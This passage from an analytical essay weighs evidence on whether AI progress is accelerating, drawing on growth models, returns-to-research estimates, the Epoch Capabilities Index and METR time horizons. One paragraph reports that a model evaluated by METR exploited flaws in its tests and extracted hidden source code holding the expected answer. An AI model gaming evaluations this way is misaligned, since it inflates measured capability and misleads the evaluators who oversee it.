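The rise after 1500 is good evidence against a sudden jump, but Garfinkel's transition could have lasted several centuries. We would need to know whether growth was already accelerating before 1500 to distinguish his account from a long hyperbola, and the data provide almost no evidence about that. Even Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the case for acceleration, calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous.

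### Faster than exponential in information technology

Records for information technology are shorter but rest more on measurements. In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and their co-authors examined six series on how cheaply or quickly machines store, transmit and process information. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. The researchers rejected steady exponential growth for all six, but could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times.

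This is probably the best historical evidence that a technology close to AI has accelerated for a long time, but it has the same weakness as the evidence on world output. Each series joins several generations of equipment, and a move from mechanical to electronic machines can raise the growth rate once without feedback. The research workforce also grew enormously over the period. Without figures for research effort, the curves can't show whether κ was positive.

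### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looks in national statistics for the side effects he would expect if computing were about to cause runaway growth, rather than fitting a curve. If consumers readily switch to information goods as their prices fall, those goods should take a growing share of spending. If computers readily replace workers, capital should take a growing share of national income, information equipment should make up a growing share of that capital, and productivity growth should speed up.

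Nordhaus found that most of these signs were missing from the American data. Capital's share of income and information equipment's share of the capital stock had risen, but so slowly that he put any singularity many decades away.

An advantage of Nordhaus's tests is that a new training method or a spending boom at a few laboratories wouldn't produce a false positive. But the tests would probably be very late to detect a feedback loop confined to AI research. Such a loop could run for years inside a few companies before it had much effect on national income, and Nordhaus's data end before companies began to use large language models widely.

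### Tests for explosive behaviour in finance

Economists who study financial bubbles also need to tell an ordinary upward drift from growth that feeds on itself. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed the most widely used test in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (2015). It regresses each change in a series on the previous level:

change in y = a + b·(previous y) + noise

The null hypothesis is b = 0, meaning that the level of the series has no effect on its next change. If b is positive, a higher level leads to a larger increase, so the increases keep growing. A regression on the whole sample can miss a bubble that later bursts, so the test repeats the regression for every possible starting and ending date and keeps the strongest result. Phillips, Shi and Yu applied it to the ratio of American share prices to dividends from 1871 to 2010, and it identified well-known episodes such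 as the dot-com boom.

For a technology, y has to be the logarithm of A, because even steady exponential growth is explosive on an ordinary scale. A positive b then means that the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the technology level. This is the logarithmic formula from the section on growth models, with b roughly equal to κ times the initial growth rate. If κ = 0.1, b is about 0.11 a year for a technology that triples every year and 0.0018 a year for an economy that grows by 1.8% a year. The second value would be almost impossible to distinguish from zero.

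The shortest period that the test examines also has to contain enough observations for a regression. With T observations in total, Phillips, Shi and Yu recommend a minimum window of 0.01 + 1.8/√T as a fraction of the sample:

| Observations in the sample | Shortest window | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,680 (monthly for 140 years) | 91 | 5% |
| 100 | 19 | 19% |
| 30 | 10 | 34% |
| 8 (yearly for 8 years) | 5 | 65% |

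With eight yearly observations, the test would have to estimate a, b and the amount of noise from as few as five points. Monthly measurements over the same eight years would give 96 observations, but most would add little information if new AI models arrived only a few times a year.

The usual thresholds also assume that the series has little or no steady trend, which is reasonable for the ratio of prices to dividends but not for a technology that improves every year. In the simplest version of the test, a single regression on a long sample, the 5% threshold for the test statistic is about −0.07. With a strong steady trend, the statistic is equally likely to fall above or below zero, so the test would classify slightly more than half of all perfectly exponential technologies as explosive. An analyst can correct this by setting the threshold from simulated exponential series with the same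 trend and noise, but the higher threshold makes real acceleration harder to detect.

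## Estimating returns to research in software and AI

A test for explosive growth uses only the record of the technology itself. With a record of research effort as well, an analyst can estimate r, the returns to research, and compare it with 1, the value above which fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips would accelerate. Erdil and colleagues set out four ways to do this. All of them start from the growth law, which takes this form between two dates t1 and t2:

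A(t2)^β − A(t1)^β = β·θ·∫R^λ dt

The integral adds up the research done between the two dates, after allowing for duplicated work.

### Four methods

The quickest method divides one growth rate by the other:

r = gA/gR

This estimate is exact on a balanced growth path. Off that path, it still works well if effort keeps rising and λ is large, but it can be far off if λ is small. For example, if a young technology has λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8. If effort grows by 10% a year and the technology starts out growing by 30% a year, the ratio of technology growth to effort growth starts at 3. Technology growth slows towards its balanced rate of 8%, but after ten years it is still about 16%, which makes the ratio about twice the true r.

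Log-linear regression estimates λ and β separately. The analyst cuts the record into short periods and fits

ln(growth rate of A) ≈ ln θ − β·ln A + λ·ln R + noise

where A is the level at the start of each period and R is the average effort during it. The approximation needs periods so short that effort hardly changes within them. It also needs A to rise in every period, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues couldn't use the method there. Longer periods would remove the declines, but effort would then vary too much within each one.

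Regression also estimates λ and β poorly when effort and technology rise together. If their logarithms have a correlation of ρ, n observations give only as much information about the separate exponents as n(1 − ρ²) observations would if the two were uncorrelated. In the American data that Bloom and his co-authors collected, ρ is 0.974, so 67 years of data are about as informative as three such observations. The ratio r is much easier to estimate.

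Maximum likelihood estimation starts from a model of growth that includes chance. One version is

dA/A = θ·A^(−β)·R^λ·dt + σ·A^(−β/2)·R^(λ/2)·dW

where dW is a random shock and σ sets its size. Research effort works like a clock in this equation. If A^(−β)·R^λ quadruples, a month brings four times as much expected growth but only twice as much random variation, just as four ordinary months would. For any values of the parameters, the analyst can calculate how probable each observed step in A was, given the level before it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood, and the estimates are the values that make it largest.

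This method can handle declines, and Erdil and colleagues recommend it where data are plentiful and the model is good. However, a wrong assumption about the noise can make its estimates unreliable. For example, the estimates of λ, β and r change substantially depending on whether we assume that all researchers have good and bad luck at the same time or that each researcher's luck is independent.

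Bayesian estimation is for fields with very little data. It combines the same likelihood with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed beforehand:

probability of the parameters given the data ∝ prior × likelihood

Erdil and colleagues chose vague priors that gave r a 90% chance of lying between 0.027 and 37.5. For computer vision, a single observation (the average rate of progress over a decade) narrowed this range to between 0.82 and 2.42.

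These results come from a single observation and partly reflect the prior. The researchers scaled the prior so that steady exponential growth was the typical outcome, and dividing the growth rates works under that same condition. Their central estimate for computer vision, 1.44, is almost the same as the simple ratio, 1.45. We also can't tell from one observation whether the growth law describes the field at all.

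### The chess program Stockfish

Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, a frequently updated open-source chess program. They have 255 observations of its strength over about a decade from 2013. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and on the advice of a major contributor to the project, the researchers convert a gain of ΔE points into an efficiency gain of exp(ΔE/143). A gain of about 99 points therefore counts as a doubling of efficiency, so the new version plays as well as the old one with half the computing power.

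They measure effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's main platform for testing changes to the program. These counts are available daily and both rise and fall, which helps to separate λ from β. But the counts partly measure how much computing power people lend to the project, and they leave out research done elsewhere that Stockfish's developers borrowed.

In 2020 the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and efficiency jumped. Under the usual bell-shaped distribution of shocks, a jump of that size would be so improbable that the fit would bend other parameters to accommodate it. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a family of distributions that allows rare, very large steps upwards. Maximum likelihood then gave these results:

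| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Doubling the tests speeds up progress by 31% |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 28% |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 | Doubling effort eventually raises efficiency by 77% |

If each doubling of Stockfish's efficiency also doubled the effort put into improving it, the growth rate would still fall by about 6% per doubling. But the estimate has a standard error of 0.15 and is only a little over one standard error below 1, so the data can't rule out self-reinforcing growth.

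The fitted exponents imply a balanced growth rate of only about 19% a year, while Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year. Stockfish was therefore improving much faster than its research effort could sustain, and its growth rate should have been falling by roughly 17% a year. Dividing the 55% by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests gives a ratio of 2.4, which misleadingly suggests that chess research easily clears the threshold.

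People may also run more tests when they expect quick gains, as they might have done once neural networks arrived. Effort and progress would then rise together even if the extra tests achieved little. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding something that affects progress only by changing effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable and found none they trusted.

### Why effort often adds nothing to the fit

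Stockfish's test counts pass the minimum test described earlier, because a model that uses them explains progress better than one in which effort has no effect (λ = 0), with a p-value of about 0.004. When the researchers fitted both models to the first 80% of the data, the model with effort assigned the remaining 20% about 16 times the probability that the other model did. They made sure that the 2020 jump fell in the first 80%. Otherwise, neither model would have predicted it, and the comparison would have favored whichever model allowed for larger deviations from its forecasts.

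The American productivity data fail the same test. The best estimate of r is about 0.25, close to the one third that Bloom and colleagues found, but the p-value for λ = 0 is 0.13. Erdil and colleagues conclude that these data alone give little reason to think that the number of researchers affected productivity.

The growth law itself shows why this happens so often. Suppose that effort and technology both grow exponentially, so that ln R = c + m·ln A for some constants c and m. Substituting this into the regression equation gives

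ln(growth rate of A) = constant − (β − λm)·ln A

A model without research effort can make the same predictions by using β − λm in place of β. On a balanced path this combination is zero, so technology in the rival model grows at a constant rate for unknown reasons. Only departures from smooth growth can separate the two explanations, and many of the departures in national productivity figures have nothing to do with research, since productivity also falls in recessions. A failed test therefore often means that effort grew too smoothly for anyone to measure its effect, or that the analyst counted the wrong researchers. It doesn't show that research is useless.

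### The estimates side by side

For four other areas of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, so they used the Bayesian method and measured effort by the number of people publishing in each area. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) applied the same approach to computer vision and language models, using counts of papers. Tadepalli divides growth in the efficiency of AI systems by growth in the staff of leading laboratories. He gives half the weight in his efficiency figure to the cost of running language models and half to three estimates of training efficiency.

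| Field | r | Range | Measure of effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests per day | Erdil and colleagues |
| AI systems, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Laboratory staff | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Authors | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Papers | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Authors | Erdil and colleagues |
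| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Authors | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Papers | Ho and Whitfill |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Authors | Erdil and colleagues |

The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, and the others are 90% intervals. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 1.2 for computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025). The same list includes a range of 1 to 4 from Forethought, which compared rates of progress in several fields with growth in the number of researchers.

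All the central estimates are well above the one third that Bloom and his co-authors estimated for the American economy, a value far too low for a software intelligence explosion. The three estimates for computer vision, near 1.2 to 1.4, agree partly because they share methods and data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

The highest figure, for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues got a doubling time of two years by combining Moore's law with a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. There may also be a selection effect, because people tend to measure progress where there has been some. Forethought cites a survey of all kinds of algorithms in which nearly half of the families had essentially not improved on large problems over several decades.

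Most of the intervals include 1 because the central values are close to it and the rates of progress are known only roughly. In computer vision, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months (95% interval: 4 to 25 months), while the number of authors nearly doubled each year. Dividing the rate of progress by this growth in authors gives an r of 1.45 at nine months, 3.3 at four months and 0.5 at twenty-five. An older analysis by OpenAI, covering 2012 to 2019, found that the computing power needed to train image-recognition systems halved every 16 months, which gives an r of 0.8 with the same growth in authors. Uncertainty about research effort adds to the uncertainty in r.

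Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models lies just above 1, but it depends on their choice of papers as the measure of effort. They also tried a measure that combines staff and computing power at OpenAI, which grew at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year. If efficiency triples every year, a continuous rate of 1.10, r is 0.96. A broader measure could raise the estimate. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year, which would give an r of 5.3.

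### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from the computing power that different models needed to reach similar scores, because they can't observe it directly. Anson Ho reviews estimates for language models in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The central estimates of efficiency gains in training range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with error bars stretching from hardly any progress to several hundredfold. A 2024 paper he co-wrote estimated 3-fold a year. His best guess is now about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

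One common approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and fit a line to the decline in their training compute. There are usually only a handful of such models, so the slope can be absurdly steep. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

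The alternative is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to computing power and date. Ho admits that one of his models assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill argues that relaxing this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

It is also unclear which improvements count as algorithmic. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so training appears more than thirty times as efficient, even though someone first had to train the large model. Ho thinks that better data, including data generated by other models, may explain more of the recent gains than new algorithms do.

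Other omissions suggest that progress is faster than the estimates show. Developers publish little about how much computing power they use after a model's initial training, so the estimates only partly capture the methods behind reasoning models. Partly to allow for this, Forethought chose a doubling time of six months, or a fourfold gain each year. It also suggests that efficiency may have mattered less than entirely new abilities, which no efficiency estimate fully measures.

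### Gains that depend on scale

A more basic problem is that an algorithm's advantage can depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this by training older and newer designs with different amounts of computing power. According to Epoch AI's article, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much computing power. Laboratories that kept scaling up would therefore have recorded rapid "algorithmic progress" for years without inventing anything further.

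When extrapolated to the largest training runs, the efficiency gains from the innovations that Gundlach et al. studied total a factor of 6,930 between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of about 2.2 a year. Tadepalli notes that only a factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year, was independent of scale. Most of the rest came from switching from LSTMs to Transformers and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data.

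To see what this does to r, suppose that measured efficiency is A = S·C^γ, where C is the computing power of the largest training runs and S is the part that research improves. Then

gA = gS + γ·gC

The Transformer's gain from 6.3 to 26 implies a γ of about 0.4. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 1.5, so scaling alone would add 0.6 to the annual growth rate of measured efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, its growth rate is 1.10, and research accounts for only the remaining 0.5. Dividing by the 0.86 growth rate of laboratory staff then gives an r of 0.58, down from 1.28 when all the growth is attributed to research.

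The choice between published rates of progress has an even larger effect. This table divides four of them by the growth of laboratory staff alone (0.86) and of staff and experimental computing power together (1.15):

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, staff only | r, staff and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times (only gains independent of scale) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2.2 times (all gains in Gundlach's study) | 0.93 | 0.70 |
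| 3 times (Ho's 2024 estimate) | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 10 times (Ho's 2026 best guess) | 2.68 | 2.00 |

The calculation is rough because the staff figures begin in late 2022, while the two lower rates mostly describe the decade before ChatGPT, when laboratory staff may have grown at a different pace. Even so, the same staff figures give an r far below 1 or far above it, depending on which rate is used.

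The first row is probably too pessimistic because it attributes none of the Transformer's gain to researchers, even though the Transformer was already more than six times as efficient at a small scale. A similar invention could bring a large gain on a fixed stock of chips, but that gain wouldn't keep growing as the Transformer's did while laboratories were scaling up.

Gundlach's evidence also has a serious weakness, because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and fewer than 10^17 for LSTMs. The figures for training runs of 10^23 operations are therefore extrapolated over at least five orders of magnitude. The experiments also don't test improvements in data or in later training. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms alone can't easily explain. He considers an explosion less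 likely than he did before reviewing this evidence, but doesn't rule it out.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

All these estimates describe research led by people. They apply to automated research only if an extra unit of AI effort has the same effect as an extra unit of human effort. β may carry over fairly well, since it mainly reflects how hard the remaining improvements are to find. λ is less likely to carry over because it depends on how the researchers work together.

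Small differences in λ could change the answer. In the chess estimates, r would pass 1 if λ were 0.48 instead of 0.39. We can't determine λ for AI researchers from data on human researchers. It might be higher if AI researchers share every result immediately, or if better software makes each of them think faster instead of adding more of them, since a faster researcher doesn't duplicate a colleague's work. It might be lower if thousands of copies of one model tend to have the same ideas.

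Computing power for experiments grew along with the staff in the historical record, and the last column of the table counts it as part of research effort. If it makes up two thirds of research spending and then stops growing, AI labour can expand only the remaining third. In the intermediate case described earlier, where labour's share of spending determines its effect, r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. No value in that column exceeds 3, even with efficiency improving tenfold a year.

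Measuring the effect of AI researchers directly would avoid some of these assumptions, but *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that experiments in the next year or two are unlikely to show much. Current systems probably can't do every part of the research, so their returns would diminish as they used up the improvements within their reach. An experiment today could therefore find diminishing returns even if a system able to do all the work would set off an explosion.

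## Fitting growth curves to AI capability measures

Estimating r requires data on research effort, which laboratories rarely publish. Capability scores are available for almost every major model, so most claims that AI progress has sped up depend on them. But capability has no natural unit, and the choice of unit can determine whether progress looks steady.

### The scale problem

Relabelling the vertical axis can turn any rising series into a straight line or a curve. A series of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years bends upwards. If we count doublings instead, we get 0, 1, 2 and 3, a straight line. The square roots of those counts are 0, 1, 1.4 and 1.7, a curve that flattens. All three versions rank the years in the same order, so we can't use a ranking of models to decide which version is right.

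The same thing happens with real models. This table uses index scores from Epoch AI and time horizons from METR (2026):

| Step | Time between releases | Rise in ECI | Rise in time horizon | Doublings of time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 months | 15.6 points | 57 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 5 months | 8.2 points | 154 minutes | 1.8 |

Progress was faster in the second step on every scale. The yearly pace rose about twelvefold when measured in minutes, but only about twofold when measured in index points or doublings. Estimating how much progress has accelerated therefore requires choosing a scale and justifying that choice.

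### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index. They assume that one number describes each model's capability and that its score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α·(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

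C, D and α aren't observed directly, so a computer estimates them together by adjusting their values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The missing scores do little harm as long as enough models have scores on both old and new benchmarks to link the benchmarks.

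The zero point and unit of the resulting scale are arbitrary. The fit stays equally good if we add the same amount to every capability and every difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every α. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1, which gives GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI's public index stretches and shifts this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the original scale equals about 24 points on the index.

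These choices only stretch or shift the axis, so a straight trend stays straight. The S-shaped curve, however, can bend a trend. On every benchmark, it counts a rise from 27% to 50% as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. Other curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

There are two reasons to take the index seriously anyway. Capability on this scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, although the method uses no data on compute. It also predicts time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest:

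time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

They report an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The median R² for individual benchmarks was 0.62. The formula implies that the horizon doubles about every 4.5 index points, so a straight line on Epoch AI's chart and an exponential curve on METR's are nearly the same finding on different scales.

A single number also leaves out differences in what models are good at. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

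### What the time horizon's unit fixes

Minutes of human work have a true zero and meaningful ratios, and they don't depend on Epoch AI's arbitrary choice of where to put 130 and 150 on its scale. But capability may not be proportional to minutes. In METR's January 2026 estimates, Claude Opus 4 had a horizon of 101 minutes, and GPT-5, released 11 weeks later, had a horizon of 214 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, AI would have progressed more in those 11 weeks than in its entire previous history.

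Measured time horizons also depend on the kind of work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), science questions, mathematics contests and software tasks all had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons can be much shorter on real work. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By then, the best models' horizons on METR's tasks had long passed 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks are also growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The comparison is imperfect because staff may give the agents harder tasks as they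 improve.

Agreement between the index and the time horizon is weaker evidence than it seems, because both join easy, older tests to harder, newer ones. Suppose a model's reliability on a single step rises from 90% to 95%. Its score on tasks with ten such steps in a row then rises from 35% to 60%. If the statistical model doesn't fully allow for this, steady progress will appear to speed up when AI models reach the longer tasks. METR's suite contains 66 very short software tasks alongside the long ones, and many of the newer benchmarks in the index test multi-step reasoning. Both measures could therefore have exaggerated the same change in 2024.

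### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's study of April 2026, mentioned in the first section, is the most thorough comparison of growth curves so far. Its four measures are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The researchers fitted eight curves to each, where y is the score and t is time:

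| Curve | Formula | What happens to the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays the same |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump to a new level and a new constant slope |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Can change once |
| Log-augmented | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
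| Power law | a + b·(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from later scores. They then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. They had chosen in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the six months after each fit.

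A single unusual AI model could change which curve performed best. The researchers therefore removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time in the daily versions, and checked whether the top curve changed. Another curve also counted as one of the best if it beat the top curve in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal significance test.

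The choice of models could also affect the results, because releasing five small upgrades instead of one large one can add points to a chart without any extra progress. The researchers repeated the analysis with only record-setting models, with only the main numbered releases of three companies, and with two daily versions of the record. Their main conclusions held in all four cases.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best on three of the measures, and a single line fit best only on the WeirdML index. The line for reasoning models was about two to three times as steep as the other line. But several accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the study couldn't establish a precise growth rate.

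The winning pair of lines benefits from hindsight. The first set of ECI fitting data ended in June 2024, when no reasoning model was on the market, so a forecaster then couldn't have known to draw a second line. The "reasoning model" label is also imprecise, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same few months. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train for them.

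The eight candidates also don't include the growth law with a constant κ above 0. If y is the logarithm of the technology level, that law gives

y = y0 − (1/κ)·ln(1 − κ·g0·t)

This curve rises to infinity much less steeply than the hyperbola in the table. The exponential candidate does match one of the models described earlier, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the technology level. Comparing the candidates therefore helps show whether growth sped up, but it doesn't directly test self-reinforcement.

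Other analyses date the change slightly differently. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with a slope 1.95 times as steep afterwards, although their method often detects false breaks in simulated data with steady growth. Both April dates come five months before the first reasoning model. One possible reason is that a broken line can't jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the level of the reasoning models.

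### METR's doubling times

METR fits straight lines to the logarithm of the time horizon, and the doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts. In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite with a larger one, which changed the estimates again:

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Yearly growth, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
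| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time falls with each later start date. A single speed-up in 2024 would produce the same pattern, because each later window contains less of the slow period before it, so the pattern doesn't show that growth is still speeding up. The first row of the new suite also relies on old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't retest.

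The change to METR's task suite shows how imprecise these estimates can be. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the fitted line steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Changes to the software that runs the tests had a much smaller effect.

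In March, METR (2026) then corrected a mistake involving regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The doubling times in the table predate the correction, but it affects the trend less than it affects individual models. By a rough calculation, taking 20% off the latest horizon and leaving the early ones unchanged would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to only about 93 days.

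A greater difficulty is that the best models are now too capable for the tasks to measure them precisely. The new suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. In January, one of the original study's main authors warned in a piece for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise these measurements are. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with the warning about figures above 16 hours.

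Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with the same tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as successes or failures. METR (2026) used five separate tasks related to AI research for its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

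*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, reports results from a harder set of tests that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgement. METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this account is right, progress didn't halt beyond the range the old tests could measure, but continued exponential growth isn't evidence that the growth rate is rising.

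### An S-curve past its midpoint

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's older data but reached a very different conclusion from METR. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025. On this reading, AI progress had already been slowing for eight months when the paper appeared in February 2026.

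The disagreement comes largely from the scale problem. METR measures errors on the logarithmic scale, so a prediction of twice the true value counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues measured errors for this curve in minutes. On that scale, a twofold error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (horizon of 173 minutes) counts about a thousand times as much as one for GPT-4 (5.4 minutes). Their S-curve therefore mostly describes the last few models, whose horizons in minutes rose almost in a straight line.

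METR had already rejected S-curves because their early part looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues agree that the data alone can't settle the question. They didn't test their curves on later models, and they presented the result as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile exponential forecasts are.

Models released since then showed within months that the simple S-curve was wrong. This kind of curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so an inflection in mid-2025, when the record models had horizons of around 100 minutes, implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same task suite. That result alone was inconclusive, since its uncertainty interval extended down to 110 minutes.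 But Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and the best models then passed 16 hours, the longest horizon METR's tasks could measure.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which an AI system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. Each component adds a steady amount to the growth rate before its inflection point and almost nothing afterwards. Several technologies that peak one after another can therefore look like one long exponential, but growth ends unless new breakthroughs keep arriving.

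In the fitted model, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. At the old doubling time of 196 days, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 173 minutes would have grown to about six and a half hours by July. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached almost twice that by February, so both the model's forecast and METR's exponential were too low.

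This doesn't refute the idea behind the model. Ge and colleagues could refit the model with a later inflection point for reasoning, and another breakthrough could postpone the plateau further. That also makes the idea hard to test, because it predicts a slowdown only if no breakthrough arrives and doesn't predict when the next one will.

### One step or continuing acceleration

Epoch AI updated its trends for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with data from 1 September 2026. Scores rose by about 6 points a year across the ten record-setting models that came before reasoning models, and by 14 points a year across the 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the earlier line, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier pace.

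On this description, the growth rate rose once and has stayed at its new level for almost two years. Self-reinforcing growth with steady outside inputs would keep steepening the line. A smooth curve fitted to all the data since 2023 would still bend upwards, because it has to connect a flat part to a steep one. An analyst who extended that curve would predict further acceleration, although the recent data can be explained without it.

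The recent part is less clearly straight. A line through the first seven of the 13 reasoning models rises by about 13 points a year, and a line through the last seven rises by about 18. A quadratic curve through all 13 bends upwards, but noise alone would produce a bend at least that large about 30% of the time. This conclusion depends uncomfortably on one model, because leaving out o1-mini, the small model that starts the series, lowers that probability to about 2%. These calculations treat the models' deviations from the trend as independent and ignore the uncertainty in the scores, which is often two or three points either way.

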